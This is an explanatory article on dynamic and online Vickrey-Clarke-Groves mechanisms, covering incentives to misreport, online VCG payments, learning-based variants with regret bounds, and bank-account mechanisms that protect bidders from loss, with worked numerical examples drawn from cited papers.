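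Only the user who gets the facility pays, and the price per period is (1 − δ) × W₋ᵢ. Suppose Nora joins the newcomer and the rival, and is known to value the facility at 10 in every period. Her index is 10, so she always gets it. The other two could achieve 77 without her, so she pays 7.7 per period, although neither of them expects more than 6 from the next use. The price is higher because, without Nora, they could try the newcomer first and switch to the rival if the trial went badly. It stays the same while Nora keeps the facility because the others learn nothing.

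The indices identify the best choice, but the organiser still needs the value of the others' best plan to set the price. If information also changes for users who are waiting, the index rule may no longer give the best plan.

### Reports that change only the rivals' payments

Participants also have to report how likely their values are to change, which can be hard to quantify. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) considers this burden in sales where bidders must pay to inspect an item to learn its value. Under dynamic VCG, bidders would report their inspection costs and the probability of each possible value, then inspect when instructed.

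The best order depends on each bidder's strike price, the highest guaranteed price at which an inspection is still worth its cost. Suppose Ben can inspect a house for 1, and it is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to him. At a price of 8, he would gain 2 half the time, which just covers the cost, so his strike price is 8. Bidders inspect in descending order of strike price until someone's value exceeds all the remaining strike prices.

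Suppose Ana inspects first, finds that the house is worth 20 to her, and wins. She pays the net gain Ben could have expected without her, 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If Ben had instead claimed a one-in-four chance that the house was worth 12 to him, his strike price would still have been 8, but Ana would have paid only 0.25 × 12 − 1 = 2. If he had claimed to be certain of a value of 9, she would have paid 8. None of these reports changes when Ben inspects or whether he wins. A loser can also raise the winner's price in an ordinary second-price auction, but he risks winning at a loss.

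Kleinberg and colleagues apply an objection that Levin and Skrzypacz raised in 2016 against other dynamic Vickrey auctions. Because some reports affect only the rivals' payments, the mechanism has many equilibria, nearly all of them inefficient. Even a slight wish to hurt a competitor or help a partner in a secret deal is enough to make a bidder lie.

An inefficient equilibrium can persist even with only two users of the machine. Ana's job is worth 10 and Ben's is worth 6, but Ben claims 12 and Ana claims 0. Ben goes first and pays nothing. Ana would have to pay 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 to go first, which would leave her with 8.8, while she gets 9 by waiting. Neither can gain by changing their report, but welfare is 15, and it would be 15.4 if Ana went first.

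This equilibrium is fragile, because Ana could report 10 without losing anything. Ben would then pay 1 for going first and would do better by reporting honestly. The objection is therefore strongest when participants have a reason to care about one another's payments, for example because they also compete elsewhere.

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a Dutch auction instead, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. A bidder can wait until the price drops to their strike price before inspecting, and can then buy immediately at that price. Bidders don't have to report probabilities. The outcome may not be the best one if the bidders differ, but every equilibrium reaches at least 63% of the best possible welfare. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, based on start-up acquisitions and US timber auctions, differences between bidders usually lowered welfare by less than one percentage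 point.

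## How does online VCG treat participants who come and go?

Online VCG fixes an honest participant's gain on arrival, so later events can't turn it into a loss. An older version, delayed VCG, gives the same gain on average but can leave an honest participant with a loss. In both versions, honesty is the best strategy only if the organiser correctly forecasts who will arrive later and the later arrivals are honest too.

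Online VCG applies to participants who come and go but, unlike the newcomer who had to try out a facility, know their values when they arrive. A café customer might value any ten-minute wireless connection in the next half hour at 50 cents, and the café has to assign its channels before it knows who else will come in. Each participant's private information is their arrival time, their departure time and their value for each possible series of decisions.

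### Lying about time

*Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) shows how a buyer can gain by delaying a bid when second-price auctions are held one after another. Jane can make one ice cream an hour, and it melts if she does not sell it. Two buyers are there for both hours and value an ice cream at 100 and 80. A third, who values it at 60, comes only for the second hour. If Jane holds a second-price auction every hour, the first buyer wins at once and pays 80, and the second buyer then pays 60. If the first buyer waits an hour before bidding, the second buyer gets the first ice cream for nothing, and the first buyer gets the next one for 60 instead of 80.

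Unlike in a single auction, bidders can affect the price they face by choosing which rivals to bid against.

Some lies about arrival and departure times are impossible or useless. Parkes assumes that people can't report before they arrive, because he defines arrival as when they first know what they want or first hear of the mechanism. Buyers gain nothing by overstating how long they can wait if the organiser hands over a ticket only at the stated time of departure. Reporting late is harder to rule out, so the payments have to make it unprofitable.

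### Planning for people who have not arrived

Parkes and Singh, in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design* (2003), treat the organiser's problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which each decision, together with chance, determines the next situation. A situation h consists of all the reports and decisions so far. Its value V(h) is the highest expected total from then on, and the organiser calculates it backwards from the last period:

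V(h) = maxₖ [R(h, k) + Σ P(h′ | h, k)·V(h′)]

Here R(h, k) is the reported value that decision k adds immediately, and P(h′ | h, k) is the probability that h′ comes next. These probabilities account for new participants arriving, so the organiser needs a forecast of who will come and what they will want.

Suppose an organiser has one concert ticket to give out on Monday or Tuesday. Ana arrives on Monday, values the ticket at 6 and needs an answer that day. Ben arrives on Tuesday with probability 0.5 and would value the ticket at 10. Keeping the ticket for him is worth 5 on average, so the best plan is to give it to Ana.

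### Paying at the end or on arrival

Delayed VCG, which Friedman and Parkes had introduced shortly before, sets all payments after the last period. Participant i pays

pᵢ = vᵢ − [R − R₋ᵢ]

where vᵢ is i's reported value for what the mechanism decided, R is the total reported value that everyone actually obtained, and R₋ᵢ is the total the others would have obtained under the best plan without i. An honest participant's utility is therefore R − R₋ᵢ.

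This difference can be negative. If Ben comes, the total is 6 with Ana and would have been 10 without her, so she pays 10 for a ticket worth 6. The proof that VCG prevents losses assumes that the chosen outcome is the best one available. The organiser's plan was the best one on Monday but may no longer be by Tuesday, so Ana can make a loss.

Online VCG uses expected totals from the moment of arrival instead:

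pᵢ = vᵢ − [V(h) − V(h₋ᵢ)]

where h is the situation when i reports, and h₋ᵢ is the same situation without i. The organiser can collect the payment as soon as no later decision affects i's value, which for Ana is Monday. An honest participant's utility is V(h) − V(h₋ᵢ), and the organiser can calculate both terms on arrival. Ana gains 6 − 5 = 1 whether or not Ben comes.

| What happens | Chance | Ana's payment, delayed VCG | Ana's utility, delayed VCG | Ana's payment, online VCG | Ana's utility, online VCG |
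|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben comes | 0.5 | 10 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben stays away | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Online VCG is ex-post individually rational whenever an extra participant cannot lower the expected total, a condition that Parkes and Singh call value-monotonicity. Some papers list it among the mechanisms that lack this property, as delayed VCG does. Parkes and Singh state the guarantee in terms of expected utility, but online VCG is also post-execution individually rational, because under its formula an honest participant's utility does not depend on later events. This holds even if the others lie or the forecast is wrong, since V(h) is still at least V(h₋ᵢ) when the organiser calculates both from the same mistaken forecast.

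Value-monotonicity can fail. Parkes and Singh give the example of a new robot that blocks the others' way. If its own task is worth 2 and its presence reduces the others' total value by 5, it is certain to lose 3, like the tenant whose presence prevented redevelopment.

### Who carries the risk

To keep a participant's gain constant, the organiser sometimes has to pay people who get nothing. Suppose Ana can wait until Tuesday. The best plan is then to hold the ticket for Ben and give it to Ana if he does not come, for an expected total of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Without her it would be 5, so she gains 3. If Ben stays away, she gets the ticket and pays 3. If he comes, the organiser pays her 3. Ben pays 6, the value of the ticket to Ana, so the organiser ends up with 3 in both cases.

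But the organiser can lose money when the supply is uncertain. Suppose Ana is the only customer, and a ticket will turn up on Tuesday with probability 0.5. Her expected gain is again 3. She pays 3 if the ticket turns up and receives 3 if it doesn't, so the organiser loses money half the time. Parkes and Singh prove that a participant's average payment is never negative if new arrivals can only make the others worse off, but the organiser can still lose money in some cases.

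The organiser must also be able to collect what participants owe. Otherwise, someone with no interest in the concert could claim a value of 6, take the 3 when no ticket turned up and refuse to pay when one did.

For a single object, the organiser can avoid paying anyone. *The Dynamic Vickrey Auction* (Mierendorff, 2013) presents a mechanism for buyers who arrive at random, in which only the eventual buyer pays and nobody regrets taking part. Under this mechanism, if Ana could wait, she would pay nothing whether or not she won, so she would gain 6 or 0 instead of a certain 3.

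### Why honesty depends on the forecast

Under delayed VCG, honesty is best for the same reason as in ordinary VCG, except that the plan maximises the expected total value from Ana's arrival on. The argument therefore holds only if the others are honest and the forecast is correct.

Online VCG follows the same plan as delayed VCG, and its payments are the same on average. If the forecast is correct, the total obtained so far plus the expected total still to come stays the same on average as time passes. So V(h) − V(h₋ᵢ) is the average of R − R₋ᵢ, as it was for Ana in the table, and a lie that does not benefit a participant under delayed VCG does not benefit them under online VCG either.

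Lying about arrival doesn't raise a participant's average gain either. If Ana is patient but says nothing until Tuesday, she gets the ticket for free when Ben stays away and nothing when he comes. Her average gain is 0.5 × 6 = 3, the same as the certain 3 she gets by reporting on Monday.

The plan must be able to postpone decisions, which Parkes and Singh call stalling. If the organiser had to decide on the day of each report, Ana, who is patient, would get the ticket on Monday at a price of 5 and gain only 1. She would gain 3 on average by reporting on Tuesday instead.

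A wrong forecast gives participants a similar reason to wait. Suppose Ana knows that Ben is ill and has only a 10% chance of coming, while the organiser still believes it is 50%. Reporting on Monday brings her 3, but waiting brings 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average. *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) gives another example, with hockey tickets. A buyer pays 450, the average value the organiser expects from a later rival. If that rival always bids 300, the buyer can pay less by arriving a day later.

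Honest reporting is therefore a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each participant's best strategy on average if everyone shares the correct forecast and the others are honest. Parkes and colleagues point out that the guarantee is somewhat stronger, because participants need to trust only the reports still to come, not those already made. In the last period, online VCG is the same as ordinary VCG, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

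Organisers rarely have a correct forecast at the start, and *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) studies how they can learn one while the mechanism runs.

### Rules that need no forecast

Jane could instead charge each winner the lowest bid that would have won in any hour when that buyer was present. The first two buyers would each pay 60, and neither could save money by waiting. Parkes and colleagues explain that honesty is then a dominant strategy, as long as a higher bid, an earlier arrival or a later departure never turns a winner into a loser. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses the same principle for requests that arrive one after another.

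The best plan does not always satisfy such a condition. In an example adapted from Parkes and colleagues, an organiser has three tickets.

- Cleo wants two on Monday and values the pair at 50.
- Ana wants one by Tuesday and values it at 90.
- Ben will come on Tuesday with probability 0.2, wanting one ticket worth 200 to him.

The best plan is to sell two tickets to Cleo and keep the third for Ben, or for Ana if he does not come. If Ana claims to need two tickets, the best plan is to turn Cleo away, and Ana gets her tickets even if Ben comes. Because she can win by asking for more, no price based on the lowest winning bid removes her incentive to lie in every case.

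Online VCG keeps the best plan and still leaves Ana worse off if she lies. If she is honest, the expected total is 50 + 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 200 = 162. Without her it is 90, so she gains 162 − 90 = 72. If she falsely asks for two tickets, the reported total is 130, and she gains 130 − 90 = 40.

Parkes and colleagues suggest a different compromise for large problems, in which the organiser uses a fast planning method and cancels any decision that breaks the condition. This keeps honesty a dominant strategy but loses some welfare.

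Ordinary auctions can sometimes reach the same outcome without asking participants for full reports. *Auctions with Dynamic Populations* (Said, 2010) shows that when buyers and items both arrive at random, a series of ascending auctions has an equilibrium with the same outcome as an efficient dynamic VCG mechanism. Buyers in an ascending auction can see when their rivals drop out, which they can't see with sealed bids like Jane's.

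### Estimating the plan by sampling

Exact planning soon becomes impractical, as it does for dynamic VCG. Online VCG's payments are easier to compute than delayed VCG's because each requires only two values, V(h) and V(h₋ᵢ), when the participant arrives. Delayed VCG has to work out every decision the organiser would have made without each participant.

Parkes, Singh and Yanovsky, in *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design* (2004), estimate these values with a method called sparse sampling. For each decision available now, the organiser uses the forecast to draw a few random next situations, then repeats the process from each of those for several periods. It then works backwards through the resulting tree, averaging over the random draws and picking the best decision at each point. With three possible decisions and six draws for each, four periods produce 18⁴, or about 105,000, endpoints.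 That number does not depend on how many situations exist, but a fifth period would raise it to 1.9 million.

If the method gets within ε of the best expected total, nobody can gain more than 4ε on average by lying when the others are honest. One ε comes from the plan, because a participant can gain by steering the organiser towards a better plan, and the other 3ε come from errors in the estimated payments.

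Sampling weakens the protection against losses because a participant's gain is now the difference between two estimates. If the true totals with and without Ana are 14 and 13.9, but the organiser's estimates are 13.8 and 14, she loses 0.2 by being honest. On average, though, such a loss cannot exceed 2ε.

Parkes, Singh and Yanovsky tested the method on a simulated café with five wireless channels over 50 periods. Up to five customers arrived in each period. They stayed for one, two or six periods and valued each period of connection at 1, 2 or 3. The organiser looked four periods ahead with six draws per decision. The researchers compared the method with a simpler scheme that offered connections at a fixed price to waiting customers in random order, with the price and length of connection chosen to maximise expected value.

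Online VCG produced more value than the fixed price as the maximum number of arrivals varied from 2 to 12. The advantage was largest when demand was moderate. With few customers, nearly everyone gets a channel, and with very many, a fixed price is enough to allocate channels to those with high values. Online VCG also generally raised more revenue.

In a smaller café with two channels, where an exact calculation was possible, sampling took less than 1% as long and reached up to 96% of the best value. Ignoring customers who would always lose a channel to better-placed ones saved more time and improved accuracy. Looking only four periods ahead limits how small ε can be. The tests measured value, revenue and time, but not how much customers could gain by lying.

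Planning methods without a known margin of error give participants a reason to lie, because a false report can correct the method's mistakes. Parkes and colleagues warn in the 2010 article that this problem is worse in online VCG. Once some participants have a reason to lie, the others can no longer count on honest reports, and the forecast that assumed them is wrong too.

### Choosing between online and dynamic VCG

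Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2009) extend dynamic VCG to participants who are sometimes out of reach and can then neither report nor pay, in *Efficient Mechanisms with Dynamic Populations and Dynamic Types*. This includes people who have not yet arrived or have already left. For participants whose private information is fixed, they show that the expected payoff on arrival is the participant's marginal contribution under both dynamic and online VCG. But the payoffs can differ once later events are known, and online VCG gives the stronger protection.

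Suppose a machine is available for two hours. Ana arrives in the first hour with a job that needs both hours. The job is worth 12 to her if finished and nothing if interrupted. Cleo wants only the first hour, which is worth 2 to her. With probability 0.25, Ben will arrive for the second hour with a job worth 20. The best plan starts Ana's job and interrupts it if Ben comes, for an expected total of 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 20 = 14. Without Ana, the expected total would be 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 7, so her marginal contribution is 7.

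Dynamic VCG charges Ana for the harm she does in each period, so she pays 2 in the first hour for taking Cleo's place. If Ben then arrives, her job stops and she has lost the 2 she paid. Under online VCG, she pays 5 if she finishes and receives 7 if Ben interrupts her.

| Mechanism | Ana's gain if Ben comes | Ana's gain if he stays away | Ana's average gain | Organiser's income if Ben comes | Organiser's income if he stays away |
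|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic VCG | −2 | 10 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Online VCG | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Ben pays 12 under either mechanism, which is what Ana's finished job would have been worth. Online VCG uses part of that money to compensate her, so the organiser's income is steadier as well. An organiser who can enforce payments and has a good forecast therefore has reason to prefer online VCG when participants know their values on arrival.

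The same method fails if values change later. In the earlier example, a newcomer's value for a facility turned out to be 10 or 0 per period after one use, and the newcomer's marginal contribution was 17. To guarantee that gain, the organiser would have to charge the newcomer their reported value minus 17. A newcomer who discovered a value of 10 could then claim it was 0, keep the 10 from the first use and receive 17, for a total of 27. Dynamic VCG prevents this by basing each payment on the others' values, but the newcomer then bears the risk of a bad trial.

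## Can VCG be run when values or the environment must be learned?

An organiser can run VCG while still learning what the outcomes are worth. Over many rounds, the decisions and payments approach those of ordinary VCG. Until then, participants can lose money despite being honest, or gain by lying. Participants who already know their own values or costs are easier to protect, and some mechanisms protect them from the first round.

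### Why estimates cause losses and lies

Suppose a firm lets either Ana or Ben use a machine each day. Neither knows what a day is worth before trying it, and the results vary. A day is worth 8 to Ana and 5 to Ben on average, so if the firm knew these values, VCG would give Ana the machine and charge her 5. But after a few lucky trials, Ana's results average 10 and Ben's average 9. The firm then charges Ana 9, and she loses 1 per day on average, although everyone has been honest. The proof that VCG prevents losses holds for Ana's estimated value, which gives her a gain of 1, but not for her true value.

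Participants can also influence what the firm learns. Suppose a day is really worth 4 to Ana and 5 to Ben, but Ben's only trial went badly and yielded 2. Because one trial proves little, the firm adds 3 to his estimate when choosing a user, but not when setting the price. If Ana reports 4, the firm tries Ben again and finds out that he should have the machine. If she reports 8, the firm never tries Ben again, and she pays 2 a day for something worth 4 to her. Under ordinary VCG, the same lie would make her pay 5.

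### Learning from reports after each round

*VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) studies an organiser, such as a cloud-computing provider, that repeatedly assigns service levels to its customers. Each customer's average value for each level is fixed, lies between 0 and 1, and is unknown to everyone. After every round, customers report how well their service worked. This is called bandit feedback because the organiser learns only about the options it chose.

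The usual measure of such learning is regret, the total shortfall compared with an organiser that knew everything from the start. Kandasamy and colleagues measure it separately for welfare, for the participants and for the seller, because welfare regret alone doesn't reflect pricing errors. Suppose Ana values an item at 0.8 and Ben values it at 0.5. If the seller always gives Ana the item but charges her 0.6 instead of the VCG price of 0.5, welfare regret is zero, but after 1,000 rounds Ana's regret is 100 and the seller's is −100.

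The price Ana should pay depends on what Ben would get without her. The organiser learns nothing about that while she has the item, so it has to use some rounds for trials. If each trial round loses about 1 in value, and M trials leave an error of about 1/√M in the price, the losses over a further million rounds are as follows.

| Trial rounds | Cost of trials | Cost of price errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
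| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The best number of trials grows like T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, and so does the total regret. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this growth rate, even if everyone is honest. With n participants, the largest of the seller's regret, the participants' total regret and n times the welfare regret is, in the worst case, at least (n − 1)^(4/3) × T^(2/3) ÷ 50 on average. Methods that only have to find the best option, without setting prices, can keep their regret near √T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

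Their own method, VCG-Learn, reaches the T^(2/3) rate. It alternates between free trials, in which every participant experiences every service level, and paid rounds, in which the organiser applies VCG to its estimates. The paid phases get longer as the estimates improve. If a set of trials takes 6 rounds, for example, 5 paid rounds follow the first set and 50 follow the hundredth.

The organiser must choose whether to base its decisions on the trial reports alone or on all reports, and whether to let its uncertainty about prices favour the participants or the seller. If Ben's value is estimated at 0.5, give or take 0.1, Ana pays 0.4 when prices favour participants and 0.6 when they favour the seller. Prices that favour participants can be negative. If Ana's service takes nothing away from Ben, the organiser subtracts a high estimate of his value, 0.6, from a low one, 0.4, and pays her 0.2.

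The table shows how fast the limits on total gains and losses grow with the number of rounds and participants.

| Reports used | Gain from lying | Honest participant's loss, prices favouring participants | Honest participant's loss, prices favouring the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials only | T^(2/3), whatever the others do | T^(2/3) | n × T^(2/3) |
| All | n × T^(2/3), if the others' reports follow a fixed pattern | √T | n × √T |

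All these totals grow more slowly than T, so their per-round averages shrink towards zero. Kandasamy and colleagues therefore call the method asymptotically truthful and asymptotically individually rational. Using all reports reduces losses because the organiser learns more, but it gives participants more ways to influence what the organiser learns.

Participants who know their values can submit them once at the start. If the organiser uses only trial reports, honesty is then exactly optimal for them, and if prices favour participants, they never make a loss, measured by the average value of each service level. A run of bad days can still cost them money.

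### How long the guarantees take to matter

The limits on the average gain from lying can be very loose in auctions of realistic length. Suppose ten bidders compete for one item, none knows its value, and their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With trial reports only, Kandasamy and colleagues' formula gives these limits.

| Rounds | Limit on the gain per round |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.2 |
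| 1 million | 0.41 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 |

No bidder can value the item at more than 1 on average, so the first limit is too high to rule anything out. The same limits apply to an honest bidder's average loss when prices favour participants. Actual gains and losses may be far smaller, because the formula covers the worst case.

In Kandasamy and colleagues' simulation of ten such bidders over 3,000 rounds, using all reports led to lower regret than using only trial reports, whichever side the prices favoured. Nine of the ten bidders did better than they would have under VCG with known values, where they would have won nothing, because they got the item free during trials.

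### Learning in a changing market

Dynamic VCG adds a further difficulty because today's decision can change tomorrow's options. Suppose the best plan gives a machine to Ana every day. Her price depends on what Ben would gain from using it day after day, taking into account how his use would wear it out. An organiser that follows only the best plan never sees Ben use the machine, so it never observes his gain or the wear.

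*Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) solves this with reward-free exploration. The organiser first tries to reach as many different situations as it can, regardless of their value to anyone, then uses the data to choose a plan and estimate every price. Regret again grows like T^(2/3) for welfare, participants and seller, and Lyu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. They assume that the market returns to the same starting point after a fixed number of steps, and that values and the probabilities of moving between situations depend linearly on known features. Honesty and protection from loss hold only asymptotically, so an honest participant can still lose in total, although the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

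Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, drop the assumption that the market restarts. They model it as an average-reward Markov decision process, in which each bidder cares about the average gain per round over an unlimited future. Without restarts, a bidder who steers the market into a bad state can do lasting damage. Leon and Etesami therefore assume that any state can follow any other in a single round with at least some minimum probability α.

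This assumption makes the market settle quickly after a change of plan. For example, if demand is either high or low and α is 0.2, the gap between the current chances of high and low demand and their long-run frequencies shrinks by at least 40% every round, so less than 8% of it remains after five rounds.

The seller learns in episodes with two phases. In the mixing phase, it follows a new plan and charges nothing while the market settles. In the stationary phase, it keeps the same plan, charges a fixed price per round and collects reports. It then updates its estimates, its plan and the prices. Every plan must use each choice in each situation at least a small fraction δ of the time, so that the seller keeps learning about choices that look bad.

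The guarantees hold with a probability that the seller can set close to 1. Regret grows at most like T^(2/3) plus εT, where ε reflects the loss from constant exploration. If the seller knows T in advance, Leon and Etesami suggest choosing ε of order T^(−1/3), so that both terms grow like T^(2/3). But a smaller ε requires a smaller δ, which increases the first term. If δ has to shrink in proportion to ε, their formula gives a regret bound that grows like T^(7/9). Honest reporting is asymptotically best only if the other bidders' reports follow a fixed pattern, but the protection from losses holds whatever the others do.

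This protection covers only the long-run average, and the early losses can be large. Under the formula for the free phase, the first episode has no free rounds, and the first price is 1 for every bidder, the most that any allocation can be worth. Suppose there are two demand levels and two possible users, Ana and Ben. With α = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and a failure setting of 5%, the first paid phase lasts about 1,750 rounds. The seller begins by choosing at random, so Ana gets the item half the time. If it is worth 0.8 to her, she loses 0.6 per round on average, or about 1,050 in total. If she later gained 0.3 per round, she would need 3,500 more rounds to recover this. The seller could start with a price of zero instead without changing the long-run rates, because the first phase has a fixed length.

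### Learning from past records

An organiser may have records of past decisions but no chance to experiment. For this case, *Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lowers the value estimates for decisions that are rare in the records. Suppose the records cover 1,000 days on which Ana used a machine, with an average value of 6, and one day on which Ben did, with a value of 9. Ben's average is higher, but if the deduction for having only one day of data is 5, his estimate falls to 4 and Ana keeps the machine.

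Pessimism helps in choosing a plan, but it doesn't determine what Ana should pay. Her price is Ben's value, which could be as low as 4 or as high as 14 with the same margin of error. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate prices from both high and low estimates. If the log covers the best plan well, the shortfalls in welfare, honesty and protection from loss all shrink at a rate of K^(−1/3), where K is the number of recorded episodes. Reducing them to a tenth takes a thousand times as many episodes.

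The method also needs a family of functions that can closely approximate the value of every plan, and can still do so when the organiser calculates values backwards one step at a time. An honest participant can still lose money if the records lead the organiser to set the price too high. Unless the organiser adds new data, the error doesn't shrink as it does in VCG-Learn, and the participant pays too much in every later episode.

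### Asking for comparisons instead of numbers

Some participants cannot put a number on their costs even after experience. A household may not know what a cooler bedroom costs it in money, but it can say which of two heating schedules it prefers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates costs from such answers and then applies VCG. It assumes that people choose the lower-cost option more reliably when the difference is larger, so that a household picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

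With a single questionnaire of K comparisons per participant, the most a participant can gain by lying and the most an honest one can lose both shrink like 1/√K, with high probability. Asking four times as many questions halves both limits. When the organiser alternates between questions and real allocations over T rounds, the totals for both grow like T^(2/3). The organiser pays participants enough during the question rounds to cover the highest possible cost of both options, so they can lose only when it applies its estimates.

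Each cost must be a linear function of known features. There must also be an option with no cost, because comparisons reveal only differences between costs and can't reveal a fixed cost that applies to every option.

Landolt and colleagues simulated households that exaggerated or understated their costs in four fixed ways. After 1,000 comparisons, the largest gain from lying was 0.03 under VCG, compared with 0.22 when the organiser paid each household its estimated cost. The simulation did not search for the most profitable lie.

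### When providers know their own costs

Exact honesty is possible if each provider knows its cost and the platform can observe the quality of its work. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a platform that chooses one provider per round and must learn how valuable each is in different conditions. Values and costs lie between 0 and 1, and each provider submits one bid at the start for all rounds.

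In the simpler mechanism, the platform tries providers without looking at their bids and pays 1 per trial. It then fixes its estimates of their values and runs VCG. Suppose it estimates X's value at 0.7 and Y's at 0.6, and their costs are 0.3 and 0.4. X offers an estimated surplus of 0.4 and Y offers 0.2, so X wins and receives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If X's true value is 0.4 and the estimate for Y is correct, Y should have won, and welfare is 0.1 lower than it would have been. But X still gains 0.2 and has no reason to lie, because its bid cannot change the estimates.

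Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and no honest provider loses money in any round. The platform bears the cost of its mistakes, and welfare regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). This guarantee requires trials in which every provider appears often enough in every condition.

A second mechanism keeps improving its choice of provider but leaves the prices fixed after the trials. Welfare regret grows only like √T, but a provider can gain up to about T^(−1/4) per round by lying. This result assumes that the best choice beats the alternatives by a clear margin in every condition. Chen and colleagues prove that if prices are set using only data from such trials, any mechanism with regret of order √T must allow total gains from lying of order T^(3/4).

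Honest providers can lose money here because the prices may be out of date. Suppose X's cost is 0.5, its estimated value after the trials is 0.65, and Y's surplus is 0.2. X's price is then fixed at 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. If later results raise X's estimated value to 0.8, its surplus becomes 0.3, so the platform chooses X and pays it 0.45, which is less than its cost.

In simulations with three providers, the second mechanism had a total regret of 528 after a million rounds, compared with 5,235 for the simpler one. Chen and colleagues also let the providers search for profitable lies and gave them more information than they would really have. This raised the second mechanism's average regret from 370 to 805 after 50,000 rounds, but only from 451 to 455 after 200,000.

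## What does it cost to protect bidders from loss across many rounds?

Protecting bidders from loss costs the seller revenue, because the seller can no longer charge them in full for items whose value they do not yet know. The cost can be large over one or two rounds but can shrink towards zero over very many.

Most researchers who study this protection design mechanisms to maximise the seller's revenue, not welfare. An organiser who only wants high welfare often needs no new mechanism. If bidders know an item's value when they bid, and one round's result does not affect later rounds, the organiser can hold a second-price auction in every round, and an honest winner never pays more than the item is worth to them.

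The no-loss constraint, post-execution individual rationality, requires an honest bidder's total gain over the whole sequence of rounds to be at least zero, whatever values the bidder turns out to have. This is a stricter guarantee than dynamic VCG's periodic ex-post participation.

### Fees paid in advance

Suppose a seller will have one item tomorrow and there is one buyer. The item will be worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 to the buyer, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and nobody knows the value today. If the seller waits until tomorrow and posts a price, a price of 1 always sells, 2 sells half the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 8 one time in eight, so each price earns 1 on average.

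The buyer's average value is 2.5, so a buyer who cares only about averages would pay 2.5 today for the right to the item. The seller then earns 2.5 instead of 1, but the buyer loses money if the value turns out to be 1 or 2, which happens three times in four.

Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2016), in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees*, describe the same temptation to charge a fee when an airline sells next week's flight to an executive who may or may not have a client to meet. They cite consumer law as a practical reason to rule out such fees. For example, a 2011 European Union law lets online shoppers return goods, which in effect protects them from loss. In a single sale, a seller who must protect the buyer from loss can do no better than post the best price.

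With two sales, the seller can do better than by setting two separate prices. Suppose an item with the same four possible values is also for sale today, and the buyer already knows what it is worth. The buyer reports that value and gets today's item along with a price for tomorrow's.

| Value today | Chance | Payment today | Price tomorrow | Buyer's average gain tomorrow | Seller's average income over both days |
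|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Any amount the buyer pays above 1 today equals the average gain from tomorrow's lower price. All the offers are therefore worth the same on average, so the buyer cannot gain by lying. An honest buyer cannot lose money, because they never pay more today than today's item is worth and can refuse to buy tomorrow.

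| Mechanism | Seller's average income | Buyer's average gain | Welfare | Buyer's worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 on both days | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Price of 1 today, fee of 2.5 for tomorrow's item | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Linked offers, as above | 2.625 | 1.5 | 4.125 | 0 |

Compared with the fee, the no-loss constraint lowers the seller's income by 0.875, or a quarter. Welfare falls by the same amount, because a buyer who values today's item at 1 faces a price of 8 tomorrow and usually does not buy. The buyer's average gain is the same with or without the protection, but it is half what it would be if the two items were sold separately at a price of 1 each.

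### How a bank account limits the charge

The linked offers are an example of a bank account mechanism, which Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2016) studied under the no-loss constraint in *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts*. The seller keeps an imaginary balance for the bidder, which starts at zero and records how much the seller may still charge in advance. Each round has three steps.

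1. The seller charges the bidder some amount, no larger than the balance, and deducts it from the balance. The bidder has not yet reported a value for this round.
2. The seller sells the item under rules that can depend on the balance.
3. The seller raises the balance by no more than the bidder has just gained from the sale.

In the example, today's price is 1, so the buyer gains 0, 1, 3 or 7, and that gain becomes the balance. Tomorrow the seller charges up to 1.5 from the balance and lowers the price in return. If the seller collects this charge today instead, the payments are those in the table of offers.

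Honest reporting is the bidder's best strategy if two conditions hold. First, it must be best in each round on its own, whatever the balance. Second, the bidder's average gain from a round, after the advance charge, must be the same for every balance. A report can affect later rounds only through the balance, so the second condition leaves the bidder no reason to misreport in order to change it.

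The protection from loss follows from the limits on the balance. If uₜ is the bidder's gain in round t after all charges, and bₜ is the balance at the end of the round, then

0 ≤ bₜ ≤ bₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Adding this up over all rounds shows that the bidder's total gain is at least the final balance, which cannot be negative.

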